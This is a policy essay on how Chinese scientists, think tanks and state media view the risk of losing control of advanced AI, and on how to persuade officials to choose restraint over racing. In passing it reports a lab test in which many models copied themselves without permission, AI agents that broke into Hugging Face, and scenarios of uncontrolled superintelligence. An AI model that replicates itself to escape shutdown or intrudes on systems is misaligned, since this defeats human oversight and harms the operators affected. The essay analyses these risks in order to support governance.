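Chinese scientists wrote about machines that humans could no longer control as early as 2015. Several of them think such a machine could threaten human survival, and at least one has signed a call for a pause. But in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down, Chinese state media and the trade experts they quoted mostly discussed whether he was trying to hold China back.

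| Who | View of losing control | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | It could threaten human survival | International rules that can stop risky experiments |
| Huang Tiejun, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | A serious danger that could arrive suddenly | A pause in 2023, stronger defences since |
| Zhou Hui, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Superintelligence could threaten human survival | A legal power to suspend development |
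| Li Yan, a national security think tank | One of two global dangers, alongside misjudgement between great powers | Governance that balances security and development |
| CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry | Very severe, but unlikely soon | Monitoring and technical preparation |
| Ma Jihua, a telecoms commentator | A story American companies tell when their lead shrinks | Nothing, since he expects no company to slow down |

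Experts in China avoid contradicting the Party in public, so their statements may not reveal everything they think. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that they have considerable freedom to speak on subjects where the leadership has not settled on a view. Many of their warnings also come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so the warnings are probably not meant to lull foreigners.

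### Scientists who take the danger seriously

Huang chairs a state-backed laboratory in Beijing. In 2015 he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that surpassed people, partly because machines could improve themselves repeatedly. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humans but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. He later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. Logogram points out that his laboratory has produced little safety research.

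Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that AI safety and capability advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. The rule could justify slowing capability development whenever safety falls behind, but Zhou has mainly used it to call for more safety research.

His laboratory has also tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission, which would make them much harder to switch off. In one scenario a model faced a surge in demand for the service it ran, and in another it was about to lose some of its computing resources. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that works on AI safety, reports that more than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers had designed both scenarios so that copying would be useful, so the result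 doesn't show that models have a drive to escape.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, argues that intelligence conflicts with obedience, because machines cannot become intelligent unless people give them some freedom and initiative. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point, that autonomy makes a superintelligence both useful and dangerous. But when Zhang said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of rather unintelligent machines, he meant unreliable neural networks and deepfakes, not a system that could defeat an army. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems, which gives him a reason to stress such problems.

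Zeng Yi, who joined Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026, has gone further towards proposing a way to stop. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's internet regulator organises. About 40 experts contributed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report warns that people could lose control as AI approaches superintelligence, and that advanced AI threatens international security "and even human survival". It proposes emergency procedures through which countries could suspend risky experiments and halt the use of dangerous models. Because the procedures would begin only after somebody had identified a catastrophic risk, they would stop a race late or not at all.

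### Cooperation and a power to stop

Governance scholars tend to write about what China and the United States could do together. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, listed possible steps in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She considers it most urgent to prevent AI from worsening military miscalculation, and wants people to keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. She also suggests that the two countries develop common tests for whether AI agents stray from the goals people give them, and notify each other of serious accidents.

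Cai gave this interview in August 2026, a month before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar proposal about notification. She doubts that the two governments will cooperate on advanced chips, training data or the core abilities of their models, all of which they would have to limit to stop a race to superintelligence.

Other scholars say China and the United States have a special responsibility. One group, writing about the talks that the two governments announced in May, warned that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that the group thought only these two countries had the resources and influence to lead a response. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua who was also on Sanders's panel, spoke that summer at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai that covered self-improving AI and global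 governance.

Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar, rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He argues that once China passes a comprehensive AI law, it should add a "safety valve" that lets the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of a particular high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He cites scientists' warnings that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could threaten human survival.

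Zhou's proposal would go further than any of the official Chinese texts, because it could halt a Chinese project before the system was finished. It resembles Amodei's request that the American government be able to block dangerous training. But Concordia AI reports that Zhou sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers that China needs a comprehensive AI law now, let alone a safety valve.

### Two think tanks, two priorities

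Li Yan directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's leading national security think tanks. In an interview that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, she warned that people could lose control of advanced AI that teaches itself, and that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other. Without good ways to manage a crisis, she said, such a misjudgement could grow into a confrontation that nobody could control.

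These are nearly the same two dangers that the self-endangerment argument describes, but Li presents them as threats to the world and criticizes only Washington. She describes American policy as a "tech war" like the earlier campaigns against the Soviet Union and Japan, and says China is responding with self-reliance, openness and supervision of risks. She sees how competition could end badly but does not conclude that China should compete less.

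The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) helps set Chinese AI standards and runs safety tests. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The report gives leaks of private data by chatbots medium priority because they are fairly mild but common. It rates loss of control over AGI "medium-low" because, though the harm would be very severe, it is unlikely soon.

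CAICT's ranking depends heavily on how it combines these factors. If a data leak would do one unit of harm and has a 90% chance of happening, its expected harm is 0.9. If a loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 1% chance, its expected harm is 10. In this example, multiplying severity by likelihood would reverse CAICT's order. CAICT seems to give more weight to how close a danger is, which is a reasonable way to divide a regulator's time but a poor way to prepare for a disaster that there may be only one chance to prevent.

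The ranking is also more than a year old. CAICT wrote it eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the internet regulator has since described extreme loss-of-control risks as emerging. CAICT did recommend monitoring the danger over the long term, but its own tests at the time concentrated on misuse. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

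### Why a call to slow down sounded like containment

Amodei published his appeal on 12 September 2026. Two days later, an editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said the essay's real purpose was to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" the same day.

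*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington in his essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He wrote that his measures would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself, because he also said that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

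The chip request makes it much harder to believe that Amodei mainly wants safety. Suppose a Chinese analyst starts out thinking he is equally likely to mainly want safety or mainly want an advantage. The analyst also thinks there is a 20% chance that someone who wanted safety would ask for chip controls, and a 90% chance that someone who wanted an advantage would. After reading the request, the analyst should lower the probability of a safety motive from 50% to 18%.

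The analyst would reach a different result by assuming that sincere safety advocates asked for chip controls just as often. Many do, because they also fear what an authoritarian government would do with advanced AI. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, argues that Chinese observers struggle to see how deeply some Americans believe this. When she explained Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years, he found them almost too simple to be true and asked whether that was all. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing follow the American debate closely but search it for a coordinated plot against China, and so miss sincere convictions and disagreements.

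Chip controls would also change China's incentives, whatever Amodei's motives. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium, the further a state trails its rival, the greater C, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, must be before the state will pause alongside it. With the assumptions used earlier, a state that trails by 0.1 will pause if C is above about 2.8. If chip controls widened the gap to 0.3, C would have to be above about 3.9.

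Chinese critics also point to Anthropic's financial interests. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's, so Anthropic would gain if Washington promoted American AI abroad. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance observes more mildly that Amodei's policy proposals overlap closely with his company's commercial interests. David Sacks made much the same complaint in Washington, so Chinese nationalism alone does not explain it.

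Some of the suspicion, however, is impossible to disprove. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes commentators who said that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. If racing and stopping are both containment, no American policy could count as evidence of good faith. The commentators, who were specialists in telecoms and trade, discussed American motives but not whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

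More careful critics ask for evidence that Washington takes its own warnings seriously. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts wonder why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal law. Others say that a country worried about advanced AI would regulate its own companies first. A law that slowed American companies would answer these critics better than more speeches would. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, adds that Beijing wants an equal part in setting the standards.

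### What people in Chinese AI companies say

Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, works on kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run AI calculations efficiently. On 13 September 2026 he wrote on his personal blog that within six months or a year AI would probably write kernels as well as he could. AI would then be helping to build its successors, a modest form of the self-improvement that worries Katzke and Futerman.

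Liu said he kept working because, if he stopped, other companies would still develop their models and end his career. "When everyone is this fixated on destroying themselves," he wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He was describing the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma from the inside, although he expected to lose his profession rather than his country.

Liu also explained why he wanted to win, comparing Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. American advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI rely on the same history, with China as the dangerous rival. Liu wants to give everyone cheap, open models, which would make it harder for one company to dominate but impossible to recall a dangerous system. Zhang reports that readers were overwhelmingly supportive, that several prominent outlets covered the post sympathetically,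 and that DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it.

Company leaders have been more restrained. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have discussed AGI in public. According to CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, they emphasised long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. These goals are compatible with building AGI as fast as possible.

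Staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek co-wrote an article for the journal *Science* with Zhou Hui and other legal experts. Concordia AI reports that the article praised Chinese rules for exempting research and open-source models, but recommended "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced systems and called for developers to provide better evidence of their safety measures.

Chinese companies' record on safety is mixed. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge. According to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but does not publish the results. She argues that companies worry more about breaking rules on political content, because a violation could immediately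 threaten their business.

By late 2026 some companies were doing more about safety. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot had limited its Kimi model's hacking abilities. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, judges that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. But the measures Concordia AI listed mostly help against misuse. In May, it had found in its own tests of advanced models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

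### Human-level AI or superintelligence?

Chinese scientists take superintelligence seriously, although some outsiders think the Chinese dismiss it and worry only about human-level AI. Huang has described machines thousands of times faster than people, Zeng's report refers to superintelligence by name, and Zhou Hui built his safety valve around it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, another senior scientist, has warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself.

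Timing may be the more important difference. In 2024 Huang expected that in about 20 years AI would be able to do everything people can, and far more quickly. The median American security professional in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey expected AI to match people in every field by 2032. Someone with Huang's forecast can believe in superintelligence and still see no need for an emergency agreement, just as CAICT can call a loss of control very severe but give it medium-low priority.

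The claim is more accurate for policy and business. Geopolitechs found that people in industry focused on American chip controls, model registration, copyright and content rules. Companies also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, which promises useful products, and fewer reasons to talk about a system that might not obey them. Liu is an exception, but he feared that a few American companies would control advanced AI, not that it would be beyond anyone's control.

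### Sabotage and the cost of racing

It is unclear whether Chinese strategists have a settled view of mutual assured AI malfunction. Concordia AI's two surveys of the Chinese debate in late 2025 describe no response to it, although Hendrycks and colleagues had published the proposal months earlier. However, strategists would have good reason to discuss sabotage in private.

Some Chinese proposals would be hard to reconcile with deterrence by sabotage. Cai suggests that both countries could agree not to use AI to attack power grids, nuclear facilities or other critical civilian infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalation includes cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply, and attackers would probably use AI to carry them out. Li's warning about misjudgement is another reason to be wary of sabotage.

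Chinese writers do argue that American policy will hurt the United States, but usually for commercial reasons. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai said Washington should fear most that further restrictions would lead to a worldwide ecosystem of open models that no longer depended on American ones. She did not think pressure would automatically make Chinese AI stronger, and expected higher costs first. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told the Global Times that zero-sum thinking would split the supply chain. Washington could accept both points and stay in the race by changing its methods.

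The Global Times editorial came closer to the self-endangerment argument. It said that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The newspaper used the danger to argue for giving China more access to technology, which could speed up Chinese AI.

Americans have also made part of the argument in person. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China in the spring of 2026, as researchers rather than government representatives, to present "the American case" on loss of control. They came back urging collaboration. A Chinese expert could agree with them about the danger without accepting that China should stop first.

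Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at least recognises, in its account of Anthropic's thinking, that a joint halt would need verification and the participation of both China and the United States.

### Whether China's leaders listen

A few experts have direct access to China's top leaders. Zheng briefed the Politburo, the Party's central leadership body, on AI in April 2025, and warned about self-improving systems that summer. Concordia AI reports that Geoffrey Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials around the same time. Neither the briefing nor Hinton's discussions show what the leaders concluded, and Zheng may not have raised the danger of self-improving systems in his briefing.

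One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese groups had gained some influence with the leadership, which had put AI safety on its agenda but not made up its mind. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping referred to loss of control, which fits this account. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* called this his first known mention of that danger specifically in connection with AI, but doubted that he was clearly worried about AI acquiring the wrong goals, the danger that concerns most safety researchers.

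Other evidence suggests that experts have much less influence. When the World Internet Conference published Zeng's report, the official accounts of its opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety. Geopolitechs finds that academic debates about AI seem to have had limited effect on policy. In 2025 leading experts founded the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its founding a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of advanced AI, but warns that the association faces substantial challenges at home.

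Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technological competition, argues that the main dispute over AI in China is between control and speed. The internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security want to keep the Party's control over information and society. The planning agency and the industry ministry want AI used throughout the economy, with a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and similar tools by 2030. The specialists in extreme risks have far less authority than either side.

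Neither the regulator nor the industry ministry has an obvious reason to want a pause in building more capable models. The regulator can satisfy its main concern by supervising what AI produces and who uses it, and the ministry can meet its targets only by getting AI adopted faster. Lee also finds little sign of support for restraint in the army's public doctrine, which has made the use of AI throughout the armed forces a formal objective since 2019.

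## Can officials accept the danger and still choose to race?

Officials can believe that superintelligence might destroy their own country and still want to build it first. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson warns that whoever wins the race to AGI would still face existential risks. He nevertheless wants a new "war philosophy" that would help the "Free World" win while averting those risks.

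Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. An official who felt that way about China might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of a superintelligence. That choice can be consistent, as when a state accepts a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% one. Whether fear leads officials to hold back therefore depends on what they want to protect and what they think threatens it.

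### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization theory studies how people come to treat something as a matter of survival. In an example from *Against Aschenbrenner* (Futerman, 2024), a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution, and nobody expects that country to bomb it. Bombing becomes a real possibility if a missile fired across the same border kills five people, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference in response.

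According to the theory, somebody with authority first declares that a danger threatens the survival of something (the "referent object") and proposes a way out. The audience whose consent matters must then agree. If it does, it will accept measures that normal politics would rule out, such as the lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The referent object is usually a state. When it is something larger, such as humanity, scholars call the process macrosecuritization. The table applies the theory to three ways of warning about superintelligence.

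| | Humanity is in danger | China endangers the nation | Racing endangers the nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually says so | Scientists and campaigners | Advocates of racing | Advocates of caution |
| What needs protecting | Everyone | The country | The country |
| What threatens it | Superintelligence | A rival that gets there first | The country's own system, or a rival it provokes |
| Who must agree | The great powers | The country's leaders and security officials | Those officials and their counterparts abroad |
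| What follows | Mutual restraint | Faster development | Restraint, if the rival will also stop |

The self-endangerment argument focuses on the danger to the nation rather than to humanity. Security officials have good reason to listen, because protecting the nation is their job. But their usual ways of protecting it include secrecy, spying, weapons and large budgets, most of which would help a country race.

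Futerman argues that treating AI as a national security issue will speed up its development unless people see AGI itself as the threat. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to AGI's danger to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China.

Five months later Futerman co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues against racing on national security grounds. The two positions are compatible, because the paper treats a superintelligence built by America as a threat to America. But an official who remembers only that superintelligence is a national security issue and that China might build it is left with Aschenbrenner's message.

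### Why great powers fail to act together

Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to make states treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity. The attempts concerning biological weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole and the spread of nuclear weapons had at least some success. The six failures concerned international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. Sears counted an attempt as a failure if a credible speaker had warned of the danger and offered a way to survive it, but states did too little to remove the danger.

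He attributed these failures mainly to rivalry between great powers. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes a contest in each country between people who want to protect humanity and people who want to protect the nation. The outcome depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of the groups on each side, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. States fail to act when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

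The attempt to control atomic energy is one of his main cases. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work. Washington offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but Moscow wanted the bombs banned first. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A moratorium on superintelligence would raise the same question of who takes the first risk.

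Matthew Rendall, who has extended Sears's work, doubts that leaders had accepted the danger. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that President Harry Truman was "only half persuaded" and that Stalin seems never to have considered international control. The case is therefore weaker evidence that officials can believe in a danger and race anyway, and may instead show what happens when a warning fails to convince them.

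Rendall argues that by the time most people recognised the danger, societies had organised themselves around nuclear weapons and would have found it hard to give them up. The risk in any one year also seemed low, so each president could leave the problem to the next. If nuclear war had a 1% chance each year, the risk would be about 4% over a four-year presidential term but 63% over a century.

Rendall thinks AI could become locked in the same way, and borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung it is. If every new generation of AI carried a 2% chance of disaster, officials might always approve one more, and after 20 generations the total risk would be 33%. A briefer could ask officials to set a limit on the total risk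 before the next decision.

### Whether the explanation fits cases of restraint

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of these weapons, is Sears's main example of success. But Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions whether it should count, because the Soviet Union publicly agreed to the ban while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

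President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty banning them, but the United States gave up fairly little because it still had its nuclear arsenal. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage would give up far more by holding back.

Belfield suggests the limits on missile defences as another example of consensus between great powers. The superpowers accepted these limits in a 1972 treaty, partly because each expected that building a shield would lead the other to build more missiles. This reasoning is close to the self-endangerment argument, and neither government had to put humanity before the nation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. However, neither side had a shield that could have won a nuclear war, so these limits, too, were easier to accept than giving up superintelligence would be.

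The missile treaty counts against a strict version of Sears's claim because it shows that officials thinking about national security can choose restraint when they see competition itself as a danger. Sears also needs a way to measure consensus among great powers separately from their actions. If the main evidence for consensus is that they acted, it cannot explain why they acted.

Scholars disagree about which attempts succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find no successes on nuclear weapons or climate change, although Sears counted nuclear winter and non-proliferation as successes. They look for an explanation in how people think about time, since accepting a warning of extinction means accepting that humanity's future may be finite. Sears's ten cases make it plausible that rivalry undermines restraint, but they are too few, and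 their outcomes too disputed, to show how much it matters.

### "Better us than them"

An official may want the more careful country to build superintelligence first, which is the logic of Tan's "saviour premium". CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) compares the danger of a Chinese AI accident with the Chernobyl disaster, which it blames on a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling". A reader could easily infer that the United States should build superintelligence first.

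The briefer's best answer is that racing reduces the care that is supposed to make the American system safer. Suppose an unhurried American project has a 5% chance of losing control, and an unhurried Chinese one has a 15% chance. If a race adds ten percentage points to each, and the United States has a 70% chance of winning, the overall risk is 18%. That is higher than the 15% risk if China had built the system alone and taken its time.

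The briefer can add that an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face. But none of this addresses the concerns of an official who mainly fears Chinese domination. The calculation also depends on China slowing down if the United States withdrew from the race.

### A secret national project

Another natural response is to bring the work under government control and hide it. Secrecy could make the system harder to steal, which matters to an official who has just heard how dangerous it is.

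Warnings from scientists have led to such projects before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme. Futerman notes that Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, later tried and failed to make the technology safe. People who brief officials about superintelligence could similarly lose their influence once a project exists.

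Katzke and Futerman would answer that rivals would probably discover the project anyway. A briefer can also point out that secrecy keeps outside experts from finding mistakes. Futerman cites the physicist Edward Teller, who helped persuade American officials of false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debates over the "Star Wars" missile shield. If a secret AI programme made a similar error about China, fewer people could correct it.

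This answer is more convincing if the briefer accepts that some secrets are necessary. A government could guard a trained model's files while letting independent experts examine the safety tests, and it could tell rivals that the project exists without telling them how to copy it. Officials who wanted a surprise advantage would still object.

### Military ownership

Once superintelligence is a matter of national security, the armed forces have a claim to run it. They are already reorganising around AI. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) reports that the War Secretary has announced Project Meridian and a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and criticises the lack of oversight. Neither is necessarily a superintelligence project, but a new command will have budgets and careers that depend on military AI.

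Armed forces usually judge a weapon by comparing it with the enemy's, but they also refuse weapons that commanders cannot rely on, and a briefer can appeal to that habit. The June 2026 memorandum already requires the AI that security agencies adopt to be "controllable". Officers could ask for evidence of control before a dangerous training run begins, rather than when the finished system is ready for use. Zweibelson wants to win, but he also wants the military profession to explain how AI's dangers differ from those of nuclear and chemical weapons.

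The weakness of this answer is that an officer may treat control as one more engineering requirement. The armed forces could then spend more on safety research without slowing down.

### Distrust of a rival's warnings

An official who believes the danger may still suspect that a rival's warnings about it are a trick. Chinese commentators took Amodei's call for a slowdown this way, and American officials can do the same with Xi's warnings. Katzke and Futerman point out that American writing gives rivals grounds for suspicion, citing an earlier essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991".

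Distrust would be especially dangerous after an accident. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, head of the AI research group EleutherAI, as saying that people would have considered the Hugging Face attack "an act of cyberwarfare" if a Chinese model had carried it out. An American official would then have had to decide whether to believe Beijing's explanation.

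The briefer does not need to argue that the rival is sincere, because a self-serving warning can still be true and American engineers can test it on American systems. Missile defence offers some encouragement. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive the arms race. Kosygin rejected the argument, but five years later his government signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Even so, an official would need inspections before trusting the rival to stop.

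### Whether the warning draws attention from nearer dangers

In September 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argued that politicians and journalists were so preoccupied with rogue AI that they had ignored a real military emergency. That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the report circulated across the military and caused alarm. Forces prepared to intercept the ship.

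A person was supervising the model, which had not escaped or pursued aims of its own. Biddle contrasts this with warnings of extinction, which he finds vague about how a language model would kill everyone. Lennard (2026) similarly complains in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts people from data centres and "AI war machines" while executives grow rich. In May a lawyer at the Brennan Center, which studies law and democracy, told The Intercept (2026) that current models were already pushing militaries towards nuclear escalation. The lawyer saw a danger of catastrophe even without an AI takeover.

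Biddle is right that the ship deserved more attention, and that officials need to know how a danger would arise before they can plan for it. But one concern may not draw attention away from the other. In November, while alarm about rogue AI was still high, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of military AI. That agreement would not have prevented the false report, however, because people were in charge throughout.

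Some remedies would help with both dangers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid accidental war, and suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Like Bessent's notification proposal, such an agreement could cover both a military error and an escaped agent.

A briefer could also begin with the ship, a real case in which a country's own AI brought it closer to war. An official can understand it without believing in superintelligence. But the obvious remedy is to check intelligence reports more carefully, so the briefer would still need separate evidence for stopping a race.

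### Other ways to make the case

Advocates of caution do not have to appeal to national survival. The table compares that appeal with three others.

| Appeal | What it gains with officials | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| National survival | A hearing from defence and intelligence officials | It invites secrecy, military control and racing |
| Humanity | A reason for rivals to act together | Few officials have the job of protecting humanity |
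| Public safety | Familiar tools, such as testing and audits | Officials may set it aside when they fear a rival |
| Democratic control | Support from legislators who fear an overmighty executive | It may alienate the executive and means little in Beijing |

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) preferred the appeal to humanity and warned that a national security approach could worsen threats to everyone. The signatures ControlAI has collected suggest that many legislators will accept such an appeal. Security professionals may be harder to persuade, since most of those the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed thought extinction from AI very unlikely.

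The appeal also raises the question of who speaks for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether the idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power. According to Belfield, Sears himself asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" Officials in Beijing would probably ask the same about an American proposal.

An official who treats AI as a public safety issue can require tests without negotiating with China or believing that AI could cause human extinction. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media, finds that some name adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others describe risks and favour prevention through ordinary regulation. But Futerman warns that once a government thinks national survival depends on winning, it will see such regulation as a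 distraction. Rules for commercial products may also leave out military projects.

Advocates can appeal to democratic control by asking who would command a superintelligence that obeyed. This appeal suits members of Congress, who could lose power to a president or a company, and it might attract voters who find extinction remote. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that technical experts warned of the danger before building a coalition with broad appeal. However, an official persuaded by this appeal might only want Congress to supervise the American project, and even a well-supervised project could lose control of its superintelligence.

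Advocates can appeal to officials' concern for the nation while making the case for cooperation. In *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that a state that neglects the survival of civilisation also undermines its own survival, and recommends "common security", in which rivals seek safety together.

A briefer speaking to legislators should probably start with public safety, because legislators can regulate companies at home and a safety argument is less likely to lead to a secret weapons programme. Defence and intelligence officials are more likely to listen to an argument about national survival. The briefer should tell them from the start that their own country's system is a threat, and in the same meeting present a plan for inspecting both sides. Officials who hear only the warning may respond with the tools they already have, such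 as a secret weapons programme.
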